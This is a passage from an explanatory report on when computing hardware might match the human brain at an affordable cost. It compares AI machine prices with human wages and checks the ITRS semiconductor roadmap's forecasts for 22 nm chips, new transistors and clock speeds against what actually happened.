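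AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) also uses wages. It counts hardware as human-level once it computes as fast as a brain and costs no more than a person. It puts human earnings at "very roughly $100/hour" and multiplies by three years of continuous use, which gives $2.6 million. Dividing AI Impacts' TEPS-based range for the brain's speed by this budget gives the required price-performance, between 0.4 and 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Most people earn much less than $100 an hour, so a machine would have to be cheaper to compete with them.

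Wages may be a poor guide to what someone would pay for the very first machine. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so companies do invest far more than $20 million in AI. But those data centres train programs or serve many customers at once, so we can learn little from them about what anyone would pay to run a single artificial worker. A comparison with wages is still useful for estimating that.

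### From purchase price to hourly cost

The range of $200,000 to $3,000,000 includes both Grace's and AI Impacts' thresholds. Dividing a machine's price by the hours it works gives an hourly price to compare with wages. Three years of continuous use is 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 hours. "Office hours" here means 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year.

| Use | Hours | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
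| Three years, continuous | 26,280 | $7.61 | $38 | $114 |
| Five years, continuous | 43,800 | $4.57 | $23 | $68 |
| Three years, office hours | 6,240 | $32 | $160 | $481 |
| Five years, office hours | 10,400 | $19 | $96 | $288 |

The hourly costs in the first row, before electricity, range roughly from a minimum wage to a professional's rate. Which row applies depends on the software. A program that can work alone can run day and night, while one that needs a person to set its tasks and check the results may sit idle all night. A $3 million machine used only in office hours costs $481 an hour, more than most employers pay anyone.

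The top of the range is 15 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. If price-performance doubles every two years, the price of a machine of a given speed falls from $3 million to $200,000 in about eight years.

### Machines on sale

Nvidia sells complete AI computers built around its GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The eight-GPU DGX-1 cost $129,000 at its launch (AIwire, 2016). The sixteen-GPU DGX-2 was priced at $399,000 (Feldman, 2018, *NVIDIA Refreshes V100 GPUs, Upgrades DGX Lineup*), and the eight-GPU DGX A100 started at $199,000 (Nvidia, 2020, *Training, Inference, Data Analytics Unified on One Platform*). All three are Nvidia's own prices.

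Prices for later machines are less certain. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia gave a figure of $200,000 in 2023 for the HGX H100, a board with eight H100 GPUs that other companies build into servers. *NVIDIA DGX H100*, a product page from the European reseller Smicro, lists Nvidia's own complete server at €396,160 before tax. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the later DGX H200 at about $450,000 but warns that it has no official price.

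The newest machines fill a whole cabinet, or rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost as one. The bank HSBC estimated its price at about $3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell AI Superchips could cost up to $70,000* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* later cited an unnamed source who put it at $2.8 to $3.4 million, and its 2026 successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at $5 to $7 million. Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million for the successor (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*), and the investment firm Bernstein expects $9.1 million (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*). Nvidia has never confirmed a list price for any of these racks.

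Estimates for the GB300, the model between those two, show roughly how uncertain these prices are. Morgan Stanley put it at about $4 million and the unnamed source at $6 to $6.5 million. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investor's newsletter, reports just under $5.0 million, based on actual purchase orders with figures slightly adjusted to hide the buyer's identity. Those orders were small, and the largest customers pay less, so part of the spread probably reflects real differences in what buyers pay. Even so, at Moore's 1975 rate, a price that is 30% too high makes the date only about nine months too late.

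The speeds are harder to interpret than the prices. Nvidia advertised the DGX A100 as delivering "5 petaflops of AI performance", or 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Data Center Dynamics identifies this as the speed for 16-bit numbers (16 binary digits each) and gives twice that speed for 8-bit whole numbers. But in its own presentation, Nvidia makes the 8-bit figure conditional on "structural sparsity", so the 16-bit figure must depend on it too.

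With structural sparsity, the chip skips half of the multiplications because half of the values, in a fixed pattern, are zero. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that programmers basically ignored the feature because forcing that many values to zero made AI models less accurate. Without sparsity, the DGX A100 peaks at 2.5 petaflops. The DGX H100's advertised 32 petaflops is an 8-bit figure with sparsity, so its ordinary 16-bit speed is a quarter of that, or 8 petaflops.

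The speeds in the table are 16-bit peaks without sparsity, and the memory figures include only the memory attached to the GPUs. The last column shows the purchase price spread over three years of continuous use.

| Year | Machine | Price | Kind of price | Peak, petaflops | GPU memory, terabytes | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DGX-1 (8 P100 GPUs) | $129,000 | List | 0.17 | 0.13 | $5 |
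| 2018 | DGX-2 (16 V100 GPUs) | $399,000 | List | 2 | 0.51 | $15 |
| 2020 | DGX A100 (8 GPUs) | $199,000 | List, starting price | 2.5 | 0.32 | $8 |
| 2023 | HGX H100 board (8 GPUs) | $200,000 | Nvidia's figure | 8 | 0.64 | $8 |
| – | DGX H100, complete server | €396,160 | Reseller's, undated | 8 | 0.64 | €15 |
| 2024 | GB200 NVL72 rack | $2.8–3.4 million | Estimates | 180 | 13.8 | $107–129 |
| 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | $5–9.1 million | Quotes and estimates | 288 | 20.7 | $190–346 |

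The DGX A100 costs $1,000 less than the bottom of the range, and the GB200 rack is right at the top. The Vera Rubin rack costs 1.7 to 3 times the upper limit. Some of the increase pays for things the GB200 rack didn't have, including about $1 million of storage.

A laboratory with $3 million can still buy the newest chips, because Nvidia also offers them in servers of eight. Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest customers will pay $55,000 per Rubin GPU. At that price, eight would cost $440,000, not including the rest of the server, though a small buyer would presumably pay more. The eight GPUs have a combined peak speed of 32 petaflops.

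The 16-bit column also understates how much faster the Rubin chips are. Nvidia widened their arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, expecting most AI work to move to those formats. According to Chu and colleagues, the chips are about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in those formats, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. Nvidia lists the Vera Rubin rack at 1,260 petaflops at 8 bits, more than four times its 16-bit speed. If 8-bit numbers are precise enough for synapses, as Carlsmith thought probable, a program modelled on the brain could run at the higher speed.

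### From peak speed to useful speed

Peak speed and useful speed are only loosely connected. Feldman reports that the DGX-2 has twice the peak speed of the eight-GPU machine before it but, according to Nvidia, trained a translation program ten times as fast. Larger memory, better links between the chips and improved software accounted for the other factor of five. Programs can also fall well short of peak. If a program reaches 40% of peak, each FLOP/s it gets costs 2.5 times the figure calculated from peak speed.

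Chips often sit idle while they wait for data. The Vera Rubin rack can fetch 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes from its GPU memory and perform 288 × 10¹⁵ operations each second, or about 200 operations per byte. An AI program can approach that ratio by fetching a number once and applying it to hundreds of inputs together. But suppose a simulated brain fetches the weight of one synapse, which takes two bytes at 16 bits, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and moves on to the next. That is one operation per byte, so the rack would run at about half a percent of its peak. Running hundreds of copies of the same mind at once would use much more of the rack's computing capacity, but it wouldn't make any one copy faster.

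Memory size matters too. Moravec noted a ratio of one byte of memory for each instruction per second, which had held throughout the history of computing and let a typical computer run through its entire memory in about a second.

AI machines no longer follow this pattern. The DGX-1 had 128 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Unveils the DGX-1 HPC Server*, which by Moravec's measure is less than a thousandth of a second's worth. The Vera Rubin rack has about a tenth as much memory for its speed as the DGX-1, or 0.07 thousandths of a second's worth. (Its ordinary processors also have up to 54 terabytes of slower memory, but counting that makes little difference.) Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ bytes for a brain is almost five times the rack's GPU memory, so a machine can be fast enough and still have too little memory for the program.

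AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* shows that the price depends on which of these abilities a buyer wants to match. In 2015, hardware that matched the brain's arithmetic cost $100,000 on the lowest estimate. Matching its communication, measured in TEPS, cost $200 million to $7 billion, and matching its long-term storage cost $300 to $3,000. One machine supplies both arithmetic and communication, so the first two figures should not be added. But if communication is the bottleneck, a brain-scale machine in 2015 would have cost at least 67 times the top of the $200,000 to $3,000,000 range.

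### The cost of owning the machine

Dividing the price by the number of hours in three years assumes that the machine is always busy during that time and worthless afterwards. The newsletter Data Gravity made a more realistic estimate for the GB300 rack, spreading $5.68 million over five years and adding $318,000 a year for data centre space. An hour on one GPU then costs $2.56 if the rack is busy 90% of the time, or $3.84 if it is busy 60% of the time. The newsletter considers utilisation a bigger influence on cost than the choice of service life.

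Service life still matters a good deal. AI Impacts assumed five years in 2015 and three in 2017. Chu and colleagues conservatively assume four, and in one configuration they get a capital cost of $3.28 per GPU-hour for the Vera Rubin rack, or $236 an hour for all 72 GPUs. Most companies that own such machines write them off over five or six years. The hardware may well run that long, but Data Gravity points out that it earns less each time a faster generation arrives. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the total yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

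Tying up money in a machine also has a cost. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar of servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, compared with 20 cents if the purchase price is spread evenly over five years. This raises the hourly cost of a $3 million machine from $68 to $82.

Electricity adds less than one might expect. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack draws 123.6 kilowatts. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads, so the sum is

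123.6 kW × 1.14 × $0.0834 per kWh = $11.75 per hour.

Adding the $82 brings the total for a $3 million rack to about $94 an hour. If the rack is busy only 60% of the time but draws full power throughout, each useful hour costs $157. By the same calculation, the DGX-2, which draws 10 kilowatts, costs 95 cents an hour for electricity and $15 an hour for the machine.

Finding somewhere to put a rack may be harder than paying for its power. According to Data Gravity, the GB300 version draws ten times as much power as a conventional rack, weighs nearly 4,000 pounds and relies entirely on liquid cooling. A laboratory with an ordinary server room would have to rent space elsewhere. Data Gravity allows $318,000 a year for this, or $36 an hour, which is three times the electricity bill above. The power connection must also handle the peak load. Epoch AI estimates that at full load a data centre draws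 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use. The other 1.44 watts go to the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling, or are lost along the way.

Forecasts based on the price of a bare chip make the machine look cheaper than it is. In the GB300 purchase orders, the GPU modules account for about $3.4 million of the $5.0 million, and getting the rack running in an existing facility brings the total to about $5.7 million. The difference used to be proportionally larger for small systems. The Foresight Institute's post, from about 2009, gives $2,500 per trillion operations a second for GPUs installed in a full system, ten times the figure for the bare graphics card in Hall's note. On that basis, the post estimates the price of a brain-level machine at $25,000 to $250,000.

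The price also includes the seller's profit. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 70%. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $30 to make. If competition eliminated this margin, the chip's price-performance would improve 3.3-fold without any technical progress, as much as it would in about three and a half years at Moore's 1975 rate.

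A laboratory shouldn't count on that. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip Google designed for itself, offers about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, and an outside buyer would likely pay more. Custom chips also don't make the rest of a data centre cheaper, and Bernstein estimates that switching to them saves only about 19% of the centre's total capital cost.

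## What did the roadmap promise for 22 nanometres, and what happened?

A forecaster in about 2005 with a budget and an estimate for the brain still needed to know how fast chips would improve. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) was the first edition of the roadmap to give 2016 as the date for the 22 nm generation. How accurate that date was depends on what one measures. Intel sold chips named "22 nm" four years early, but the wiring on logic chips, which do arithmetic, reached a 22 nm half-pitch about a year late.

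### How the industry made its roadmap

In twelve working groups, 839 volunteers produced the 2001 edition. Eight groups followed a chip from design through manufacturing to packaging, and the other four covered topics that affect every stage, such as measurement and safety. A little over half of the volunteers worked for chipmakers. The rest came in roughly equal numbers from equipment and materials suppliers and from universities and research institutes. A central committee, with two to four members from each of the five sponsoring regions, coordinated the groups and edited the result. Full editions came out in odd years and corrected tables in even years.

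The committee started with overall tables that gave the half-pitch, gate length and chip size for each year. The working groups then derived their requirements from these. If lines were to be 65 nm wide in 2007, for example, the lithography group could work out how precisely a machine had to align one layer with the next. Many rows depended on a "driver" row in the overall tables, so when the committee moved the half-pitch forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default.

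This procedure tended to produce ambitious targets. The 2001 ITRS based its central targets partly on "the compelling economic strategy of maintaining the historical high rate of advancement". Its editors called the tables a "top-down business incentive" that would offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative about their own requirements.

The 2001 tables cover every year up to 2007, then only 2010, 2013 and 2016, the end of the 15-year horizon. The 22 nm entry is in the last column, and nobody had a manufacturing process in mind for it. The committee calculated it by starting from 65 nm in 2007 and multiplying the half-pitch by 0.7 every three years, which gives 45, 32 and then 22 nm.

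The number 22 came partly from tidying up the older sequence of generations, which ran 100, 70, 50, 35 and 25 nm. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the design working group, shows how the committee replaced it with 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm, which follows the 0.7 rule more closely from the existing 130 nm generation.

The 2016 date for 22 nm, which outsiders later took for the industry's expectation, came from the most optimistic of three schedules. The ITRS committee considered these schedules for memory chips in its 2000 update. All three had 130 nm arriving in 2001 and a new generation every three years in the long run, but the next step was either 100 nm in 2005, 100 nm in 2004 or 90 nm in 2004. Extended at the same rate, they reach 22 nm in about 2018, 2017 and 2016. The committee used the third schedule for its tables and labelled it the "Best-Case Opportunity".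 The 2001 edition has the same dates.

### The red brick wall

The roadmap colour-coded its targets. White meant that manufacturers were already refining a solution, yellow meant that they knew of a solution but still had to develop it, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture the target. Later editions added a grade for targets that a temporary workaround could meet.

A red number could mean either that the experts agreed the industry would reach the target, perhaps late, but didn't trust any of the proposed methods, or that they agreed it never would, because progress would stop or some workaround would make the target irrelevant. Readers couldn't tell from the colour which was meant. Kahng defined a red brick more bluntly as anything that "REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment".

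In the 1999 edition, so many table cells turned red at the 100 nm generation that the editors warned of a "Red Brick Wall", which could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later, they warned that the industry could hit it as early as 2003. Most of that change probably came from a faster schedule rather than worse technical problems. The wall was still at 100 nm, but the 1999 tables had memory chips reaching that generation in 2005, and the 2001 tables had them reaching it in 2003.

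The problems were real. The insulating layer under a transistor's gate was already less than 2 nm thick and leaked current. Existing lithography could not print the smallest patterns planned. Within 15 years, fast processors were on course to produce 25 times more heat than their packages could carry away.

Chip features kept shrinking despite these problems. According to the 2005 ITRS, manufacturers began production of memory chips with a 90 nm half-pitch in 2004. Engineers had solved some of the problems marked in red with new materials and worked around others. They also gave up on some targets, most visibly those for clock speed. In the 2001 roadmap, most of the red cells began within five years of publication. Unsolved problems that close may be normal in a 15-year plan for an industry that gets its production machines only one to two years before it needs them.

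### What each edition said about 22 nm

The roadmap tracked three kinds of chip separately: DRAM, a computer's main memory; flash, storage that keeps its contents without power; and logic, which covers processors and other chips that compute. The table shows when each was due to reach a half-pitch of 22 nm, according to the summary tables in the editions from 1999 to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007).

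| Edition | DRAM | Flash | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No date (35 nm in 2014, the last year covered) | Not listed | No date (40 nm in 2014) |
| 2001 | 2016 | Not listed | 2016 |
| 2003 | 2016 | Not listed | Between 2016 (27 nm) and 2018 (21 nm) |
| 2005 | 2016 | Between 2015 (23 nm) and 2016 (20 nm) | 2016 |
| 2007 | 2016 | 2014 | 2016 |

The DRAM date never moved because the long-run assumption behind it stayed the same. From 2003 on, the committee took 90 nm in 2004 as its fixed point and assumed that the half-pitch would halve every six years, which gives 45 nm in 2010 and 22.5 nm in 2016.

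But manufacturers had been moving faster than the roadmap predicted. The committee surveyed DRAM makers and found that they had reached 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2000, 130 nm in 2002 and 90 nm in 2004, a generation every two years. At that pace, they would have reached 22.5 nm in 2012. The committee kept expecting a return to three years per generation, although it had made the same assumption in 1994 and been wrong. Kahng's slides repeat the forecast of a slowdown, with the caveat "but….so we have said before".

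The survey also showed that the 2001 edition was a year early in dating 130 nm DRAM to 2001. The makers' data dated it to 2002, under a stricter definition that required customers to have approved the product.

The logic column is harder to read because its definition changed. In 2001 the committee measured lines of polysilicon, the material then used for transistor gates. The 2003 ITRS added a row for the metal wires that connect the transistors, which were further apart than the polysilicon lines. The table uses the row for metal, but the polysilicon row still had 22 nm in 2016. In 2005 the committee noticed that logic makers were ahead of its figures for metal. It redefined the measurement and assumed a new generation every two and a half years until 2010, which brought the 22 nm date for the wires back to 2016.

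### Early or late?

The 22 nm generation, judged by its name, arrived four years before the roadmap's date of 2016. Intel's Ivy Bridge processors went on sale in April 2012. Other manufacturers took about two more years to sell logic chips with comparable names, so Intel's launch did not meet the roadmap's requirement that a second company follow within three months. An arrival date of 2014 would still have been two years early.

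In Intel's process, neighbouring gates were 90 nm apart and the tightest wires were 80 nm apart, a half-pitch of 40 nm. On the lowest metal layer, which the roadmap used for logic, the wires were 90 nm apart, a half-pitch of 45 nm. The 2005 and 2007 tables had logic reaching 45 nm in 2010. The chip was therefore about two years late by the roadmap's own measure, although it seems to be four years early.

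Intel and other chipmakers had kept introducing a new name every two years, while the wires shrank more slowly. Starting from 90 nm in 2004, that two-year cycle puts 22 nm in 2012, the year the name came into use.

Memory chips did beat the roadmap on actual dimensions. In 2011 two partnerships, Intel with Micron and Toshiba with SanDisk, introduced flash chips with half-pitches of about 20 nm. That was three years earlier than the 2007 edition predicted and about four years earlier than the 2005 edition predicted. Flash is the easiest kind of chip to shrink because most of it is long, straight, evenly spaced lines. DRAM followed in about 2014, roughly two years ahead of the roadmap, when Samsung began mass-producing a "20 nm" generation. The DRAM lead is approximate because DRAM labels don't exactly match real dimensions, though they are closer than logic labels.

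Starting in 2013, flash makers stacked memory cells in layers and let the lines get wider again, because adding layers was a cheaper way to increase capacity than making the pattern finer. The 2007 table projected a half-pitch of 9 nm for flash in 2022, which no manufacturer reached.

Logic chips were close to schedule. Intel's "14 nm" process of 2014 had wires 52 nm apart, a half-pitch of 26 nm, while the roadmap's 2005 and 2007 editions had forecast 28 nm for that year. The first logic chips with a half-pitch of about 22 nm came in 2017, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped its "10 nm" process. The 2003 edition predicted this date best. Interpolating between its figures for 2016 and 2018 puts a 22 nm half-pitch in late 2017.

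| What counts as 22 nm | Roadmap's date | Reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a logic process | 2016 | 2012 | 4 years early |
| Half-pitch of flash | 2014 to 2016 | 2011 | 3 to 4 years early |
| Half-pitch of DRAM | 2016 | About 2014 | About 2 years early |
| Half-pitch of logic wiring | 2016 (2001, 2005 and 2007 editions) | 2017 | 1 year late |
| Half-pitch of logic wiring | Late 2017 (2003 edition, interpolated) | 2017 | On time |

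By 2020, the delay in logic had grown to two years by the IEEE's reckoning. The 2005 and 2007 tables had 18 nm arriving in 2018, but the IEEE's 2020 edition of the successor roadmap described the industry as "barely in the 18 nm generation", although it was already selling chips named "5 nm".

For forecasting the price of computing, the number of transistors that fit on a chip matters more than the distance between wires, and the roadmap predicted transistor density surprisingly well. The 2005 ITRS projected 8.8 million transistors per square millimetre for mainstream processors in 2012 and 22 million in 2016. Ivy Bridge matched the 2012 projection, with 1.4 billion transistors on 160 square millimetres, or 8.8 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's P100, the GPU in the DGX-1 of 2016, had 15.3 billion on 610 square millimetres, or 25 million per square millimetre.

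The exact match for 2012 must be partly luck. Chips differ a good deal in how much of their area goes to densely packed memory, and a GPU isn't the kind of processor the committee had in mind. Still, the P100 beat the density projected for 2016 even though its wires had a half-pitch of about 32 nm, not the 22 nm the roadmap assumed. Designers had evidently found other ways to fit transistors into the space, much as Moore had described in 1975.

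### How chips got there: printing finer lines

In lithography, light shines through a patterned mask, and a lens projects a reduced image of the mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest half-pitch that a machine can print is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the mask, the coating and the illumination. For a single exposure it can't fall below 0.25.

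From the early 2000s, the best machines used 193 nm light. In air, the numerical aperture (NA) must be less than 1, and good lenses reached about 0.93, so the resolution limit was 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or 52 nm. The 2001 working groups planned to move to 157 nm light, which would have required calcium fluoride lenses, but they were already complaining about the material's quality and supply. They expected to need a different technology for the 45 nm generation and beyond.

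Chipmakers dropped the 157 nm plan and instead put water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography. Light bends less on its way from glass into water than from glass into air, so the lens can focus a wider cone, and NA rises to about 1.35. The smallest printable half-pitch becomes 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nm, though about 40 nm is easier to manufacture. Intel's tightest 22 nm wires had a half-pitch of 40 nm, so the company could print them in one exposure.

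In 2005 the lithography group thought immersion could stretch to 32 nm if chemists found fluids and lens materials that bent light more strongly than water and existing glass. Those fluids and materials never reached production either. Manufacturers turned instead to double patterning, which gets around the limit by building one dense pattern in two stages. In the simplest version, a machine prints every second line with one mask and the lines in between with another. The drawback is that the two sets of lines can be misaligned. If the second set lands 3 nm too far to the left, the gap to the left of each of its lines is 3 nm too narrow and the gap to the right is 3 nm too wide. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) lists measuring such errors among the technique's unsolved problems.

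Another version avoids the second mask for the fine lines:

```
1. print lines         #####       #####
2. coat their sides   |#####|     |#####|
3. remove the lines   |     |     |     |
```

The manufacturer prints lines at a spacing the machine can handle, deposits a thin film on their sides, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for every line, at half the original spacing, which serve as the stencil for the next step. Because the film grows on both sides of the same line, the walls can't be misaligned the way two separate exposures can. The method suits the long parallel lines used in flash, which is a large part of why flash reached 22 nm first. Logic has more irregular patterns and needs additional masks to cut the lines into pieces. Every extra stage raises the cost of a wafer.

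### New transistors

A working 22 nm chip needed more than finer lines, because small transistors leak. The gate of a transistor acts as one plate of a capacitor. A voltage on it draws charge into the channel, the strip of silicon beneath, and the charge lets current flow. A thinner insulator between gate and channel strengthens this effect, so engineers had thinned the insulator with each generation. But when the insulator is less than 2 nm thick, which is only a few atoms, electrons pass through it by quantum tunnelling, and current leaks even when the transistor is idle.

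The strength of a capacitor is proportional to κ/t, where t is the thickness of the insulator and κ is its dielectric constant, which depends on the material. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a κ of 3.9, while hafnium compounds have a κ of around 20. A 5 nm layer of a hafnium compound therefore works about as well as 1 nm of silicon dioxide, but it leaks far less because leakage falls steeply as thickness increases. Such materials are called high-k dielectrics.

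Manufacturers changed the gate from polysilicon to metal at the same time. When a transistor with a polysilicon gate switches on, the part of the gate next to the insulator loses its free charge, which has the same effect as a thicker insulator. This would have cancelled some of the benefit of the new insulating material. Metal has enough free charge to avoid the problem.

The 2001 edition predicted high-k dielectrics for around 2005, and by 2005 the expected date was 2008. The later date was about right, since Intel began selling processors with high-k dielectrics and metal gates in November 2007. Fast processors got the new gates first, and most mobile chips followed several years later. The experts had expected low-power chips for portable devices to need the material first, because leakage drains a battery even when the device is idle. Kahng expected fast processors to follow in 2007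 or later.

Current also leaked between the two ends of the channel, and thicker insulators did not stop it. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel and controls the silicon near the surface well, but it has little influence further down. When the channel is very short, current can leak through this deeper silicon. A FinFET reduces this leak by making the channel a thin upright fin, with the gate wrapped over the top and both sides. No part of the fin is far from the gate, so the transistor switches off more completely. It can also run at the same speed on a lower voltage.

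According to the 2001 ITRS, FinFETs might enter manufacturing by about 2007. The 2005 edition listed them as one of three parallel paths, alongside improved flat transistors and flat transistors built in a very thin film of silicon, and left the choice to manufacturers. Intel introduced FinFETs with Ivy Bridge in 2012, under the name tri-gate, and other makers of logic chips followed from about 2014. FinFETs were needed later than the experts had expected, partly because high-k dielectrics kept flat transistors viable for a few more years.

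### The technologies that came late or not at all

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, was supposed to take over when ordinary light could no longer print small enough features. It uses light of 13.5 nm, which by the formula above allows half-pitches down to about 10 nm with a numerical aperture of 0.33. But air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mask has to be a mirror too. The machine makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second.

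In 2001 the lithography group named EUV as a candidate for the 45 nm generation, due in 2010. A rival method, which would have projected the pattern with a beam of electrons, has since disappeared. In 2005 the group still thought EUV might cover everything from 45 nm to 16 nm. Chips made with EUV didn't reach customers in volume until about 2019, nine years after the 45 nm generation was due. The delay was mainly because the light sources were for a long time too weak to process enough wafers per hour. By then, flash, DRAM and logic had all passed 22 nm without EUV.

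The roadmap planned a move to larger wafers that never happened. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round wafer of silicon, and since about 2001 the leading factories have used wafers 300 mm across. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each chip would get cheaper if processing the wafer cost less than 2.25 times as much. The 2001 edition scheduled the change to 450 mm for around 2013, and the 2005 edition moved it up to 2012. Equipment makers were reluctant to pay to redesign nearly every machine in the factory for a handful of customers.

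| Change | Expected (edition) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High-k dielectrics | Around 2005 (2001) | 2007 |
| FinFETs | About 2007 (2001) | 2012 |
| EUV | 2010, as one candidate (2001) | About 2019 |
| 450 mm wafers | Around 2013 (2001), 2012 (2005) | Never |

These results are poor compared with those for half-pitch, which makes sense because engineers could meet a half-pitch target by any method. When 157 nm light failed, they used water immersion, and when EUV was late, they used double patterning. A prediction about EUV could be met only by EUV itself. An old roadmap's dates for dimensions are therefore more reliable than its account of how the industry would achieve them, but only for dimensions that manufacturers could reach in several ways. Gate length turned out not to be one of these.

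The roadmap's 2012 date for 450 mm wafers came from an economic model. The 2005 editors explained that they had adopted it mainly "to induce the working groups to focus" on the technical problems, and the committee did not present it as a prediction. Kahng's slides list "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the roadmap's standing tensions, and the table does not show which of the two the 2012 date was.

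### Did the roadmap make itself come true?

If a roadmap can cause the progress it describes, its success is weaker evidence of foresight, because it may partly reflect the industry's ability to carry out a plan. The editors conceded that this was partly true, and coordinating suppliers is a plausible mechanism. According to the 2005 ITRS, suppliers have to deliver early versions of their machines and materials two to three years before the first production. A shared date makes it less likely that a lens maker, for example, will spend a fortune on a machine that stands idle because the coating isn't ready. Kahng even wrote that without such coordination the industry "cannot progress".

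The record only partly supports the idea that the roadmap was self-fulfilling, because for years the industry ran well ahead of schedule. The 1994 roadmap assumed three years per generation, but manufacturers took two. According to the 2003 ITRS, companies treated the targets as dates to beat because whoever got there first would lead the market, and this competition quickly made the roadmap's tables obsolete. On this account, the roadmap set a minimum pace, and its dates were wrong because it sped the industry up.

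The wafer project had an official date and years of discussion behind it, but no one was willing to pay for it. The roadmap's editors pointed out that participants had no obligation to meet any target. In 2009 they reported that several goals for simulation software had slipped because research funding had fallen short, and they considered the lack of money a worse problem than the technical difficulties. Evidently, a published date could help companies coordinate investments they already wanted to make, but it couldn't make them want to invest.

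Later events support this. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and helped pay for its research on EUV and 450 mm wafers. EUV reached production about seven years later. By the time logic wiring reached 22 nm in 2017, the ITRS had ceased publication, and so few companies were left at the leading edge that they could agree on dates directly with their suppliers.

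A simpler explanation for much of the agreement between plan and outcome is that the committee extended a trend that had held for decades, and the trend continued. Kahng compared the roadmap to a car whose drivers "looked mostly in the rear-view mirror". An outsider could have produced similar dates for half-pitch by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and there is no comparison case without a roadmap to show how much difference it made. The coordination probably did help, since suppliers have long lead times and a common calendar is a simple way to plan around them. But the evidence doesn't show that it moved the arrival of 22 nm by more than a year or two in either direction.

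## Why did processors not reach the clock speeds the roadmap projected?

The roadmap predicted transistor density surprisingly well, but its clock speeds were far too high. A processor's clock is the regular pulse that paces its circuits, and engineers count the pulses in gigahertz (GHz), or billions per second. The 2001 edition had processors running at 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. According to Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, clocks climbed to roughly 3 to 4 GHz by the early 2000s and have not improved in nearly two decades. (That is slightly too strong, since a few desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.)

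This error is serious for anyone forecasting brain-scale computing, because a chip's peak speed is proportional to its clock speed. A forecaster who took the number of arithmetic units from the density tables and the clock speed from the 2016 column would have overestimated the chip's peak speed by a factor of seven to ten. At Moore's 1975 rate, that makes the predicted date for brain-scale computing about six years too early.

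### How the roadmap arrived at 28.8 GHz

A processor divides its work into steps, like an assembly line, and each step has to finish within one tick of the clock. The roadmap measured the length of a step in inverter delays. An inverter is the simplest logic circuit, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Clock speeds can rise because transistors switch faster or because designers divide the work into shorter steps.

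Until 2000, processor clock speeds doubled with every chip generation. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) attributes a factor of about 1.4 to faster transistors and another 1.4 to dividing the work into shorter steps, each taking one clock cycle. The roadmap's design group expected the gains from shorter steps to run out, because a clean clock pulse could not be made shorter than six to eight inverter delays. Each extra step also used up two or three delays in the circuits that hold results between steps, and basic operations such as adding two 64-bit numbers needed 14 to 16 delays. The group therefore fixed the step at 16 delays from the 90 nm generation on and projected that clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistor speeds.

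An inverter delay is about 14 times the switching delay of a single transistor, for which Kahng's slides give 0.16 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 2016. One tick then lasts

16 × 14 × 0.16 ps = 36 ps,

which means a clock of 28 GHz. The same sum gives 11.4 GHz for 2010 and 19.4 GHz for 2013, so the clock table is little more than the transistor table in different units. Nothing in the sum allows for heat.

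The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2007) explains that the working group derived the transistor delays for high-performance chips from a target. The group required switching speed to rise by 17% a year, the historical rate, and adjusted voltages, dimensions and other inputs in a simulation until the speed met that target. The resulting transistor leaked a lot of current.

### Dennard scaling

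For a long time a forecaster could safely ignore heat. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it runs faster while the power per unit of chip area stays the same. The power a transistor uses for switching is

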